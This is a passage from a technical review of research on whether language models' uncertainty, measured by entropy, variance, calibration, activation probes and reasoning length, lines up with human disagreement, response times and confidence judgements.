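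## A 2026 study of outputs, hidden activations and accuracy

The varying number of answer options could explain much of the 2025 survey results. In a larger study released in May 2026, Moore, Roberts and colleagues used two sets of questions that always have four options. On these questions, the match between models' outputs and people's disagreement was moderate at best. The researchers also compared models with people's response times and looked for human-like uncertainty in the models' internal states.

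The 2026 study tested the base and instruct versions of 15 Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Most of its measures were probabilities and entropies like those used in 2025. All of them came from a single answer by an unaltered model, without dropout copies or repeated sampling, so the study provides no new evidence on variance or standard deviation.

| Question set | Questions | Content | Answer format | Human data |
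|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Over 14,000 | Academic and professional subjects | Four options | None (calibration only) |
| ProtoQA | 8,724 | Opinions, in the style of the game show *Family Feud* | About five options on average | Answer shares |
| CamChoice | 504 | Reading comprehension | Four options | Answer shares |
| Coane | 421 | General knowledge | Four options, or open | Answer shares and response times |

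The measure of human disagreement was the entropy of people's answers divided by its maximum.

The Coane set comes from Coane and Umanath's *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (2021). They divided the questions into four groups by source. For each group, 49 people aged 55 or over answered the multiple-choice version online, with no time limit. Other older adults, between 54 and 67 per question, answered the open version. Only the open version allowed the replies "don't know" and "don't remember".

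### Alignment of the outputs

| Test | Correlation between model and human uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Coane, multiple choice, disagreement | Weak to moderate |
| Coane, multiple choice, response time | Sporadic, depending on the model |
| Coane, open answers, response time | Almost none |
| CamChoice, disagreement | Sporadic, depending on the model |
| ProtoQA, disagreement | Consistent but very weak |

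The results on ProtoQA are consistent partly because the dataset is large. Before any correction for multiple tests, a correlation of 0.02 is significant with its 8,724 questions, while the Coane set needs a correlation of about 0.10. The models also did a different task from people, who had given their own answers to prompts such as "name something that might protect you from sun", whereas the models chose from a list of those answers.

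Larger models were more accurate but not more closely aligned with people. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the factual sets.

The better match on general knowledge may reflect how hard the questions are. Nearly everyone chooses the right answer to an easy question, but people's answers vary more when few of them know the right one. Obscure facts are also likely to be rare in a model's training text, so people and models may be uncertain about the same questions because neither has learned the answers. This would explain the weaker match on ProtoQA, whose questions have no factual answers. It would also make the result weak evidence about the fan effect, in which people hesitate over facts they have learned.

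Research on exams supports the link between model uncertainty and question difficulty. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) predicted the share of students who would answer each question correctly in three sets of exam questions, including the Cambridge reading questions from which CamChoice comes. Adding the uncertainty of several models to features of the text improved the predictions substantially. One of their two uncertainty measures was the probability of the correct answer, averaged over ten orders of the options. This measure requires an answer key and reduces the effect of a model's preference for particular letters, which may be why they found a useful signal while Moore and colleagues found an inconsistent one.

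### Response times

Response time measures hesitation, so this part of the study is the closest to the fan effect. Moore and colleagues treat the average time as a measure of individual uncertainty, citing Hick's work on choices between signals. But the times in the Coane set are much less controlled than Anderson's. People took an average of 9.4 seconds to choose a correct answer and 10.7 seconds to choose a wrong one, compared with little more than a second in Anderson's experiment. They probably spent much of that time reading, so a longer response time could reflect a longer question rather than more uncertainty.

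The times for open answers have a more serious problem, because "don't know" took 11.4 seconds on average, while correct answers took 17.8 and wrong ones 18.4. Suppose these averages held for every question. If 90% of people said "don't know" to an obscure question and the rest answered wrongly, the average time would be 12.1 seconds. If 90% answered a familiar question correctly and the rest said "don't know", it would be 17.2 seconds, so the familiar question would count as the more uncertain one.

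Moore and colleagues averaged over all respondents, so the lack of alignment on open answers may be due to the human measure. They compared open answers only with response times, which had already shown little relation to the models' uncertainty in the multiple-choice test. The result therefore can't show that alignment disappears when a model produces its own answer.

The researchers prompted the models to put their answers in braces and calculated uncertainty over the whole output, the part before the closing brace, and the first token alone. Only Falcon 3 10B's uncertainty correlated significantly with response time, and only when calculated over the whole output, so the correlation probably came from text generated after the answer.

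### Predicting disagreement from activations

A model's layers represent each token as a list of numbers called activations, typically thousands per layer. Moore and colleagues tested whether these numbers contain information about human uncertainty that the outputs don't reveal. They gave each model the multiple-choice Coane questions, recorded the activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$ at the last token of the prompt, and fitted a linear regression for each layer:

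$$\hat{u} = b + \sum_k w_k h_k$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the predicted human uncertainty, and $b$ and $w_k$ are the constant and weights fitted to the human data. Researchers call such a regression a probe. The team trained separate probes to predict human disagreement, average response time, and average response time for correct answers. They used tenfold cross-validation, fitting each probe on nine tenths of the questions.

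For nearly every model, the probes predicted disagreement better than they predicted response time. Their predictions of disagreement tended to improve in later layers, while the quality of their response time predictions stayed fairly flat. In Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human disagreement, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure. The best probe also did substantially better than the best output measure in the other models.

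This gap does not show that the model has human-like uncertainty that its outputs hide, because the probe was trained on about 379 questions with known human disagreement, whereas the output measures used no human data. A fair comparison would train a second regression on the output probabilities. The two figures are also different statistics, Pearson's coefficient for the probe and Spearman's for the outputs.

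A probe can also succeed by using clues unrelated to the model's own uncertainty. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, warns that a probe trained to separate two sets of items will use anything that separates them. A question's text is a strong clue to its difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes a study of medical exams in which numerical representations of the questions' text were the best predictors of difficulty.

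The Coane set has an obvious clue of this kind, because a question's style or subject could reveal which of the set's four groups it belongs to. One group came from online quizzes, and another consisted of questions that earlier studies had found very hard for students. If differences between the groups accounted for 15% of the variation in human disagreement, a probe that identified only the group would reach a correlation of 0.39. Researchers could check whether the probe relies on this clue by training it on three groups and testing it on the fourth.

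The standard check on probes would not settle the matter. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that does well on random labels has memorised them. Testing for this is useful with words, which occur in both the training and the test data. Each Coane question occurs only once, so cross-validation already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising it. Here, the probe should instead be compared with one trained on the text alone or on the activations of an untrained model.

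Even if a probe passed these tests, it would not show that the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method, which arises because the probe and the model are trained separately. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

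Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, ran such a test for difficulty. Their best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how hard people found competition mathematics problems. When they shifted the activations of a small mathematics model towards "easy", the model solved more problems, so the direction affects behaviour. However, difficulty is not the same as disagreement, because a question that everyone gets wrong in the same way is very hard but produces no disagreement.

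Moore and colleagues infer from their probes that models may resemble groups of people more than individuals. However, the human response times they used are also group averages, and are noisier. If random variation made up half the variance in average time between questions, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42. Average times for correct answers are even noisier on hard questions. In the hardest quarter of the set, people chose the right answer 29% of the time, so each average covers about 14 people.

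### Expected calibration error

The study also measured the models' calibration with the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 35 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 70% in the second, so both gaps are 0.1. The expected calibration error is also 0.1, although the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

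The result depends on how the answers are divided into bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that using 15 bins of equal width produced a large calibration error when there were only 200 answers. Their alternative, which Moore and colleagues used, puts the same number of answers in each bin and adds bins until one more would make accuracy fall from one bin to the next.

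On the multiple-choice Coane questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. This standard is lenient because it uses the best of more than a dozen measures for each model. Calibration was weaker but still substantial on MMLU and CamChoice. Calibration was also strong for open answers, especially with average top-k entropy, even though those answers showed almost no alignment with people's response times.

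Entropy is not a probability, which makes these errors hard to interpret. The study divides each entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one to get a confidence. The maximum depends on how many tokens the measure includes. If a model divides its probability equally between four answers, it gets very different confidences:

| Entropy measure | Maximum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice entropy, four options | ln 4 | 0 |
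| Top-10 entropy | ln 10 | 0.40 |
| Top-100 entropy | ln 100 | 0.70 |
| Total entropy, vocabulary of 100,000 | ln 100,000 | 0.88 |

A model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so none of these confidences is calibrated.

Total entropy can also make calibration look better than it is. When a model puts all its probability on the four letters, its confidence by this measure always lies between 0.88 and 1. If it answers 93% of easy questions correctly, its calibration error on them will be small even if its entropy is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. When confidence stays within a narrow range that happens to match average accuracy, calibration error is low but the confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

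### Whether models are better calibrated than people

Moore and colleagues report that people's average calibration error was 0.226 on multiple-choice questions when confidence was based on disagreement, 0.210 on multiple-choice questions when it was based on response time, and 0.445 on open-answer questions when it was based on response time. They conclude that the models tend to be better calibrated than people, but the comparison does not support this because they calculated the errors for models and people differently.

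For people, they took the gap between accuracy and confidence on each question and averaged the gaps. For models, they put the questions into bins first. Within a bin, overconfidence on one question cancels underconfidence on another, so for any bin $B$

$$\left|\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}(\text{acc}_q-\text{conf}_q)\right| \le \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\left|\text{acc}_q-\text{conf}_q\right|$$

For example, suppose people's confidence is 0.7 on two questions, and their accuracy is 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. The error is 0.2 when calculated for each question separately, but zero when both questions are in one bin, because their average accuracy of 0.7 matches the confidence.

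Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can lower a model's calibration error but never raise it. They found that an image classifier's error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. People's error of 0.226 is therefore an upper limit on what binning the same data would have given, and the binned figure could be much lower.

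Applying the human formula to the models would not be fair either. A model's single answer is either right or wrong, so its accuracy on a question is 1 or 0. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidence $p$, it has a gap of $1-p$ when it is right, which happens with probability $p$, and a gap of $p$ when it is wrong. The expected error is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

At 80% confidence this is 0.32, which is higher than both human figures for multiple choice, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Binning both solves the problem.

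The human figures also don't measure how confident people were in their answers, because nobody asked them. If 70% of people choose the right answer and 10% choose each of the other three, the entropy is 0.68 of its maximum. The group's "confidence" is then 0.32, which is 0.38 below its accuracy, however confident each person felt. The paper gives no formula for converting response time into confidence, but a short time presumably means high confidence. A person who quickly and rightly says "don't know" then counts as confident and wrong, which may explain part of the error of 0.445 for open answers.

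Models may still be better calibrated than people on these questions. To find out, researchers would need to ask people to rate their confidence in each answer and bin those ratings the same way as the models'.

### The effect of instruction tuning

On the Coane questions, nearly every output measure matched human disagreement less well in the instruct models than in their base versions. Calibration on the multiple-choice questions was also worse for many measures. For open answers, though, results for some measures suggested that instruction tuning might improve calibration.

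Other groups have found the same loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU. They ran each instruct model both with and without the chat template, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The calibration error rose in all six pairs, four of which appear here:

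| Model | Base | Instruct, without chat template | Instruct, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

Across all six pairs, instruction tuning added 0.131 to the error on average and the template added another 0.027. These results suggest that the tuning itself causes most of the loss of calibration. Moore and colleagues used chat templates where a model had one, so their comparison mixes the two effects, and nobody has separated them for alignment.

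Müller and colleagues found that many instruct models put nearly all their probability on one answer, whatever the question. One likely reason is how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for a high score rewards confident guessing.

The study measured alignment with Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on how the questions rank by uncertainty. Where alignment fell, tuning must therefore have changed this ranking. Overconfidence alone would not explain the loss, because a model could become more confident on every question, and so worse calibrated, without changing the ranking. Tuning might change the ranking by teaching the model something new, or by making the differences in entropy so small that a preference for a particular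 letter determines the order.

### Larger models and other people

All 30 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than those in wide use in late 2026, so the lack of a trend between 1 and 13 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger models. Lugoloobi and Russell tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that probes predicted human-rated difficulty better in larger models, so model size may affect activations differently from outputs.

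Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and their uncertainty can change along the way. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and put nearly all their probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Results from short questions with immediate answers can't be used to predict which pattern a new model will follow.

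The human data are just as narrow, because which questions are hard depends on age. On one group of the Coane questions, older adults gave the correct open-ended answer 24% of the time, compared with 2% for students in an earlier study. The two groups' rankings of the questions by difficulty correlated at only 0.54. A model whose uncertainty matches that of people in their sixties could therefore be a worse match for students.

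## Repeated judgements, word guesses and response times

One small group of researchers ran the fan effect and survey experiments. Other groups have compared models with people on different tasks, and one of their results is the best evidence so far in favour of variance. When people judge the probability of the same event several times, their answers vary most for events they consider about as likely as not, and language models show the same pattern.

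### Repeated probability judgements

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, give the example of someone who looks out of the window and judges the chance of rain. On one theory, the person recalls a few similar days and counts how many were rainy. If it rained on a share $p$ of all such days in memory and the person recalls $N$ of them, the judgement varies between occasions with a variance of

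$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

With five recalled days, the variance is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0095 when $p$ is 0.05. A plot of the variance against the mean is an inverted U, and people's repeated judgements follow this shape.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for the curve in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, and asked for the probability of single events and combinations, such as a day in England in 2025 being rainy and cold. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 1, giving a number between 0 and 1. In all four models, the variance of the five answers was highest for middling probabilities. The larger models had lower curves, meaning that their repeated answers varied less.

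The human measure is one person's inconsistency, and the model measure is the variance of a stated number across repeated samples. Roberts and colleagues instead tested the spread across dropout copies of a model, which leaves out the uncertainty within one copy that repeated sampling measures. The inverted U is therefore compatible with the null result in Mistral and SOLAR.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the curve with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler. It adds a second step to the recall of examples, in which the person adjusts the result towards the middle because a small sample is unreliable. Someone who draws one red ball from an urn of unknown red and blue balls should not conclude that every ball is red. With no other information, the best estimate of the share of red balls is 0.67. If $\beta$ is the strength of the adjustment (1 in the urn example), the mean $m$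 and variance $V$ of repeated judgements are

$$m = \frac{Np+\beta}{N+2\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V = \frac{N\,p(1-p)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

Eliminating $p$ gives the relation between them:

$$V = \frac{m(1-m)}{N} - \frac{\beta(N+\beta)}{N(N+2\beta)^2}$$

The first term is the inverted U. The second lowers it by a constant, so the variance reaches zero before the mean reaches 0 or 1. In a rival theory, people misremember some of the examples, counting a rainy day as dry or the reverse. This theory predicts the same means but no second term. Sundh and colleagues used this difference to compare the theories and found that the Bayesian sampler fit the human data better. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the language models' answers did not clearly fit either theory better. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-word prediction can be rewritten as a form of Bayesian inference, under assumptions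 that may not hold for individual tokens.

The adjustment also makes judgements inconsistent with one another. By the rules of probability, the chance of A, plus the chance of B without A, minus the chance of A or B, is zero. The Bayesian sampler instead gives $\beta/(N+2\beta)$, which is 0.14 with five recalled examples and $\beta$ at 1. People's answers give a total above zero, and so did the models'. This is weaker evidence than the variance curve, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question would also give a total above zero. Newer models still make such errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a related rule and found that their coherence differed about 4.5-fold, but it did not measure the variance of their judgements.

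### How a limited scale produces the curve

The inverted U may be weak evidence of how models or people judge probabilities, because answers limited to the range from 0 to 1 tend to produce it anyway. If the mean is $m$, the variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$, which also follows an inverted U as $m$ goes from 0 to 1.

Several simple kinds of noise make the variance follow the curve, but an upper limit alone does not. The table gives the variance of repeated judgements for three of these kinds of noise, with the amount of noise chosen so that the three variances are equal at a mean of 0.5.

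| Mean judgement | Sampling 25 examples from memory | Constant noise, with answers cut off at 0 and 1 | Constant noise in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0064 | 0.0096 | 0.0041 |
| 0.07 | 0.0026 | 0.0055 | 0.0007 |
| 0.04 | 0.0015 | 0.0034 | 0.0002 |

The variance is highest in the middle of the scale in every column, but the columns differ in how soon it falls. With constant noise, it stays almost flat until the mean is close to the end of the scale. Sundh and colleagues use this difference to argue that constant noise can't explain human judgements. For the language models, Zhu and Griffiths drew fitted curves but didn't measure how well they fit. A variance estimated from five answers is also very rough, with a typical error of about 70% if the answers follow a bell curve. The plots show that the models' variance is lower near 0 and 1, but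 not which process makes it lower.

Token probabilities show a similar curve even when the model states no judgement. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that repeatedly measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the same prompts. A service can return slightly different values each time, although in theory they should be identical. The fluctuations were largest for probabilities near the middle of the range and shrank towards 0 and 1.

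A more basic problem with using the curve as evidence for variance is that, if the variance depends only on the mean, it adds no information about which questions cause more doubt. Under simple sampling, dividing the variance by $m(1-m)$, as Pellett and Valbuena do for quantities with two limits, would give $1/N$ for every question. Zhu and Griffiths compared the shapes of two curves, but a model could match the human shape while giving middling answers to questions people are sure about. A stronger test would be to collect repeated judgements from people and models on the same questions, remove the effect of the mean, and correlate the remaining human and model variances.

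### Next words and longer texts

Variety between people's answers is easier to study than one person's inconsistency, and researchers began comparing it with the variety of model outputs before the first typicality experiment. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) used four tasks for which several people had each written a text from the same starting point. They measured how much pairs of human texts differed in wording, grammar and meaning, and did the same for pairs of texts sampled from a model. The models' texts varied more than people's on open-ended tasks (stories and conversation) and less on translation and simplification, where the content is fixed.

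Giulianelli and colleagues used distances because computing the entropy of a long text would require summing over too many possible texts. For models, they measured a kind of spread across repeated samples, not a variance of probabilities. The models were small and specialised, including a GPT-2 trained on stories, so the finding that models vary too much may not apply to chatbots.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, reduced the problem to a single word. They used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 English passages. For each point they compared the shares of people who gave each word, $p(w)$, with the shares in a model's samples, $q(w)$, using the total variation distance:

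$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. If people split 60–40 between "dog" and "cat" and a model splits 90–10, the distance is 0.3. If the model splits 40–60, the distance is 0.2, even though the two distributions have the same entropy. The distance depends on which words the model expects as well as how uncertain it is, so a poor score is not direct evidence against entropy.

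| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.42 |
| BLOOM (176 billion weights) | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, trained further on passages from the corpus | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 options | 0.82 |

Two halves of the same group differ by 0.42 largely because each half has only about 20 guesses. GPT-2's distributions had much less random error because they came from 1,000 samples per context, so the measured gap of about 0.2 between GPT-2 and people is probably smaller than the real one. Ilia and Aziz estimated that GPT-2 would match people only if human distributions replaced about 60% of its own.

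GPT-2's distance from people was greatest where people's own guesses varied most. Part of this is likely to be chance, because when many words are plausible, 40 guesses scatter over them unevenly and any two samples will differ. The best predictor of GPT-2's distance was the distance between the two halves of the human group, which rises for the same reason. The model could also be handling open contexts badly.

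In this experiment, GPT-2 was better calibrated to the word that actually came next than the human guesses were, even though it failed to reproduce their distribution. Its expected calibration error was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human guesses.

### Simulated survey respondents

Poor results like ChatGPT's became common over the next two years. Market researchers and social scientists have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents, and the models' answers vary far less than people's do.

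The broadest measurement comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, who converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and ran 50 models on them. The best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers on text experiments, against 93% for a second group of people. Repeated answers to a single question varied much less than people's did, even at a temperature of 1:

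| Model | Variability across runs, as a share of variability across people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

In one experiment, Fred says a new laptop cost $51, and participants rate the probability of ten possible prices. People put only about 19% on $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,001, since Fred might have been rounding or joking. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run.

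When Wu and colleagues increased the number of runs of Gemma 4 from 5 to 50, its match with people's average answers did not change. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, a 2026 study of how people and a model interpret "only" and "even", the model's ratings for "only" did not vary. It gave the highest possible rating on every trial, even at a temperature of 1.

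Wu and colleagues got better results by asking models how a group of people would divide between the possible answers. For Gemini, the median distance from the real human distribution on text experiments fell from 0.29 with repeated sampling to 0.11. The model evidently has information about human disagreement that its own answers don't reflect. But a forecast of other people's answers doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty, because a model can predict that people will be divided without being uncertain itself.

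Researchers can also create variety by giving each simulated respondent a different description, in which case the spread comes from differences between the prompts. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated attitudes to retirement and found more diversity among simulated respondents when their descriptions included real survey answers than when they contained only demographic facts. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) likewise found that variance rose with the amount of information in the prompt, though it stayed far below the human level for all three chatbots.

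In that study, the chatbots' average ratings were lower than people's on items that people rated low and higher on items that people rated high. Averages closer to the ends of a scale leave less room for disagreement, so these exaggerated averages may explain some of the missing variance. Training could also have reduced the variance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs less diverse, but cautions that this does not establish the cause in the models it tested.

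This evidence does not yet show whether variance is a useful measure of human-like uncertainty. Uncertainty alignment depends on whether a model's answers vary more on the questions that divide people, rather than on whether they vary enough overall. Most studies of simulated respondents report the amount of variance but not how the questions rank by it.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares simulated and human answers to 22 candidate survey questions, on topics such as how often people walk and how long they keep their windows open. The researchers registered the predictions before the real survey. Ranking the questions by average answer gave much the same order for simulated respondents as for people, with a correlation of 0.71, but the simulated variance was too low. After the researchers trained the model on an earlier round of the survey, its answers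 reproduced the ranking of the questions by variance, but the variance was still too low.

This result supports variance across simulated respondents as a measure of disagreement among people. Its main weakness is that the model needed human answers from the same survey series. Variance on a rating scale also depends on the average, so a model that predicts average answers well will get part of the variance ranking right even if it cannot otherwise identify which questions are divisive. With 22 questions, it would be hard to tell how large that part is.

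### Response entropy and response times

Disagreement and variety do not directly measure hesitation, which is what people show in the fan effect. The largest test of hesitation uses Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given the instructions and a participant's earlier choices, Centaur assigns a probability to each option the participant could choose next. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

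Binz and colleagues then calculated the entropy of these predictions and compared it with nearly 4 million response times. They cited Hick's law, but fitted the logarithm of time to the logarithm of entropy. That corresponds to a different curve,

$$T = cH^b$$

which predicts a time close to zero for a choice with hardly any entropy, whereas Hick's law includes a constant.

| Source of the entropy | Conditional $R^2$ |
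|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.87 |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B without the extra training | 0.75 |

A conditional $R^2$ includes variation that the statistical model attributes to lasting differences between groups in the data, such as slow and fast participants, so Centaur's figure does not mean that its entropy explains 87% of the variation in response times. If those differences accounted for 70% of the variation and entropy for another 5%, the conditional $R^2$ would be 0.75. Comparing the rows is more informative and shows that Centaur's entropy predicts response times better than the other two.

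*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that this advantage is unsurprising. Centaur learned to reproduce the probabilities with which people choose, and if human response times follow the entropy of human choices, any model that copies the choices will also predict the times. On this view, the result confirms a regularity in people but provides no separate evidence about how the model processes a choice. The objection is sound as a point about mechanism, but it matters less to someone who only wants a measure that rises and falls with human hesitation, because Centaur's entropy does so even though the model was given no response times.

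The Llama row is the relevant one for ordinary language models, but it is hard to interpret without a figure for a model that leaves entropy out. Practice may also contribute to all three results. People tend to get faster during an experiment, and their choices become easier to predict as a model is given more of them, so time and entropy could fall together even if neither depended on the difficulty of a particular choice. Still, these results are the strongest evidence linking a model's entropy to hesitation. The 2026 study found hardly any such link on general-knowledge questions, but its models were not trained on human choices and were not given earlier answers from the same people.

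### The length of a model's reasoning

For models that write out their reasoning, the number of tokens they write before answering is closer to response time than any probability is. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and others at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types. They counted tokens because a model's computing time depends on the hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids took the most of both.

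*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations for the model DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average between problems of the same type and 0.97 between the averages for the seven types. The 0.97 is less informative about uncertainty, since it mainly shows that both people and models spend longer on coloured grids than on sums. The 0.57 is closer to what is needed to measure hesitation, and it leaves about two thirds of the variation between problems unexplained.

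Hu and Wang repeated the test with two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss on six of the seven types. All the correlations within types were positive, from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared three reasoning-effort settings and found no difference in how closely the models matched people. But on some tasks, including arithmetic, the setting barely changed the number of tokens, so the match could hardly have changed there.

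Vankov and colleagues questioned whether token counts reflect difficulty at all, because a model can write at length about 2 + 2, which suggests a learned habit of verbosity. Hu and Wang responded with pairs of easier and harder arithmetic problems, and the harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence, because a sum with three numbers takes more tokens to write out than a sum with two. Carrying is a better test, since it adds a mental step without making the question longer. People were significantly slower on sums that required carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

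Question length was a serious confound in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where it had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. If token counts had a correlation of 0.7 with length, that alone would make token counts and response times correlate at about 0.47, which is not far below the average for DeepSeek-R1. The study controlled for length, and the relation between token counts and response times remained highly significant for the larger gpt-oss model. Hu and Wang did not correct their correlations for length.

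Even when token counts rank problems in the same order as people's response times, the two measures can differ in how they vary within a single problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. The models wrote more when they failed, whereas people spent less time, apparently because they gave up. A long trace from a model and a short response time from a person may therefore both be signs of being stuck.

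The match also depends on how a model learned to reason. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which smaller models were trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models.

Reasoning length is neither a variance nor an entropy, so these results don't support one measure over the other. They do suggest a new way to look for the fan effect. A model that replies in one word can't show the delay that Anderson found for studied sentences, but a model that reasons in writing could. Researchers could give a reasoning model the 26 sentences, ask about each pair, and check whether it writes more when the lawyer has been to three places than when the lawyer has been to one.

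## Whether a model's uncertainty should resemble a person's

Researchers who look for a measure of model uncertainty that agrees with people's uncertainty assume that it would be useful. Those who ran the fan effect and survey experiments give three main reasons why.

One argument for making a model's uncertainty resemble a person's is that people interpret a model's confidence as they would a person's. Moore, Watson and colleagues imagine a model that describes itself as "mostly certain" when it is 60% certain. They suggest that listeners may take that phrase to mean about 90% and trust the answer too much, though they cite no source for either figure.

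Moore, Roberts and colleagues argue that if models were uncertain where people are, users could safely rely on the expectations they have learned from dealing with one another. People already seem to bring such expectations to language models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people guess what others know. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will probably assume that the friend also writes good sentences, and people generalise about language models in the same way.

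The third reason is that a model with human-like cognition could serve as an ethical test subject in psychology, as Roberts and colleagues suggest. A model that classified penguins as readily as robins would not help researchers plan a typicality experiment.

These reasons call for different kinds of resemblance. The "mostly certain" example is about scale, meaning which number goes with which words, but uncertainty alignment is a correlation, so scale doesn't affect it. If a model's certainty were always two thirds of what people would express (60% where they would say 90%, and 40% where they would say 60%), the correlation would be 1, yet listeners would misread the model every time. The other two reasons do require a model to be uncertain about the same questions as people.

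### How far people overestimate a model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its wording. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

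In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, another 179 read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The table compares the results. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

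| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
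| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

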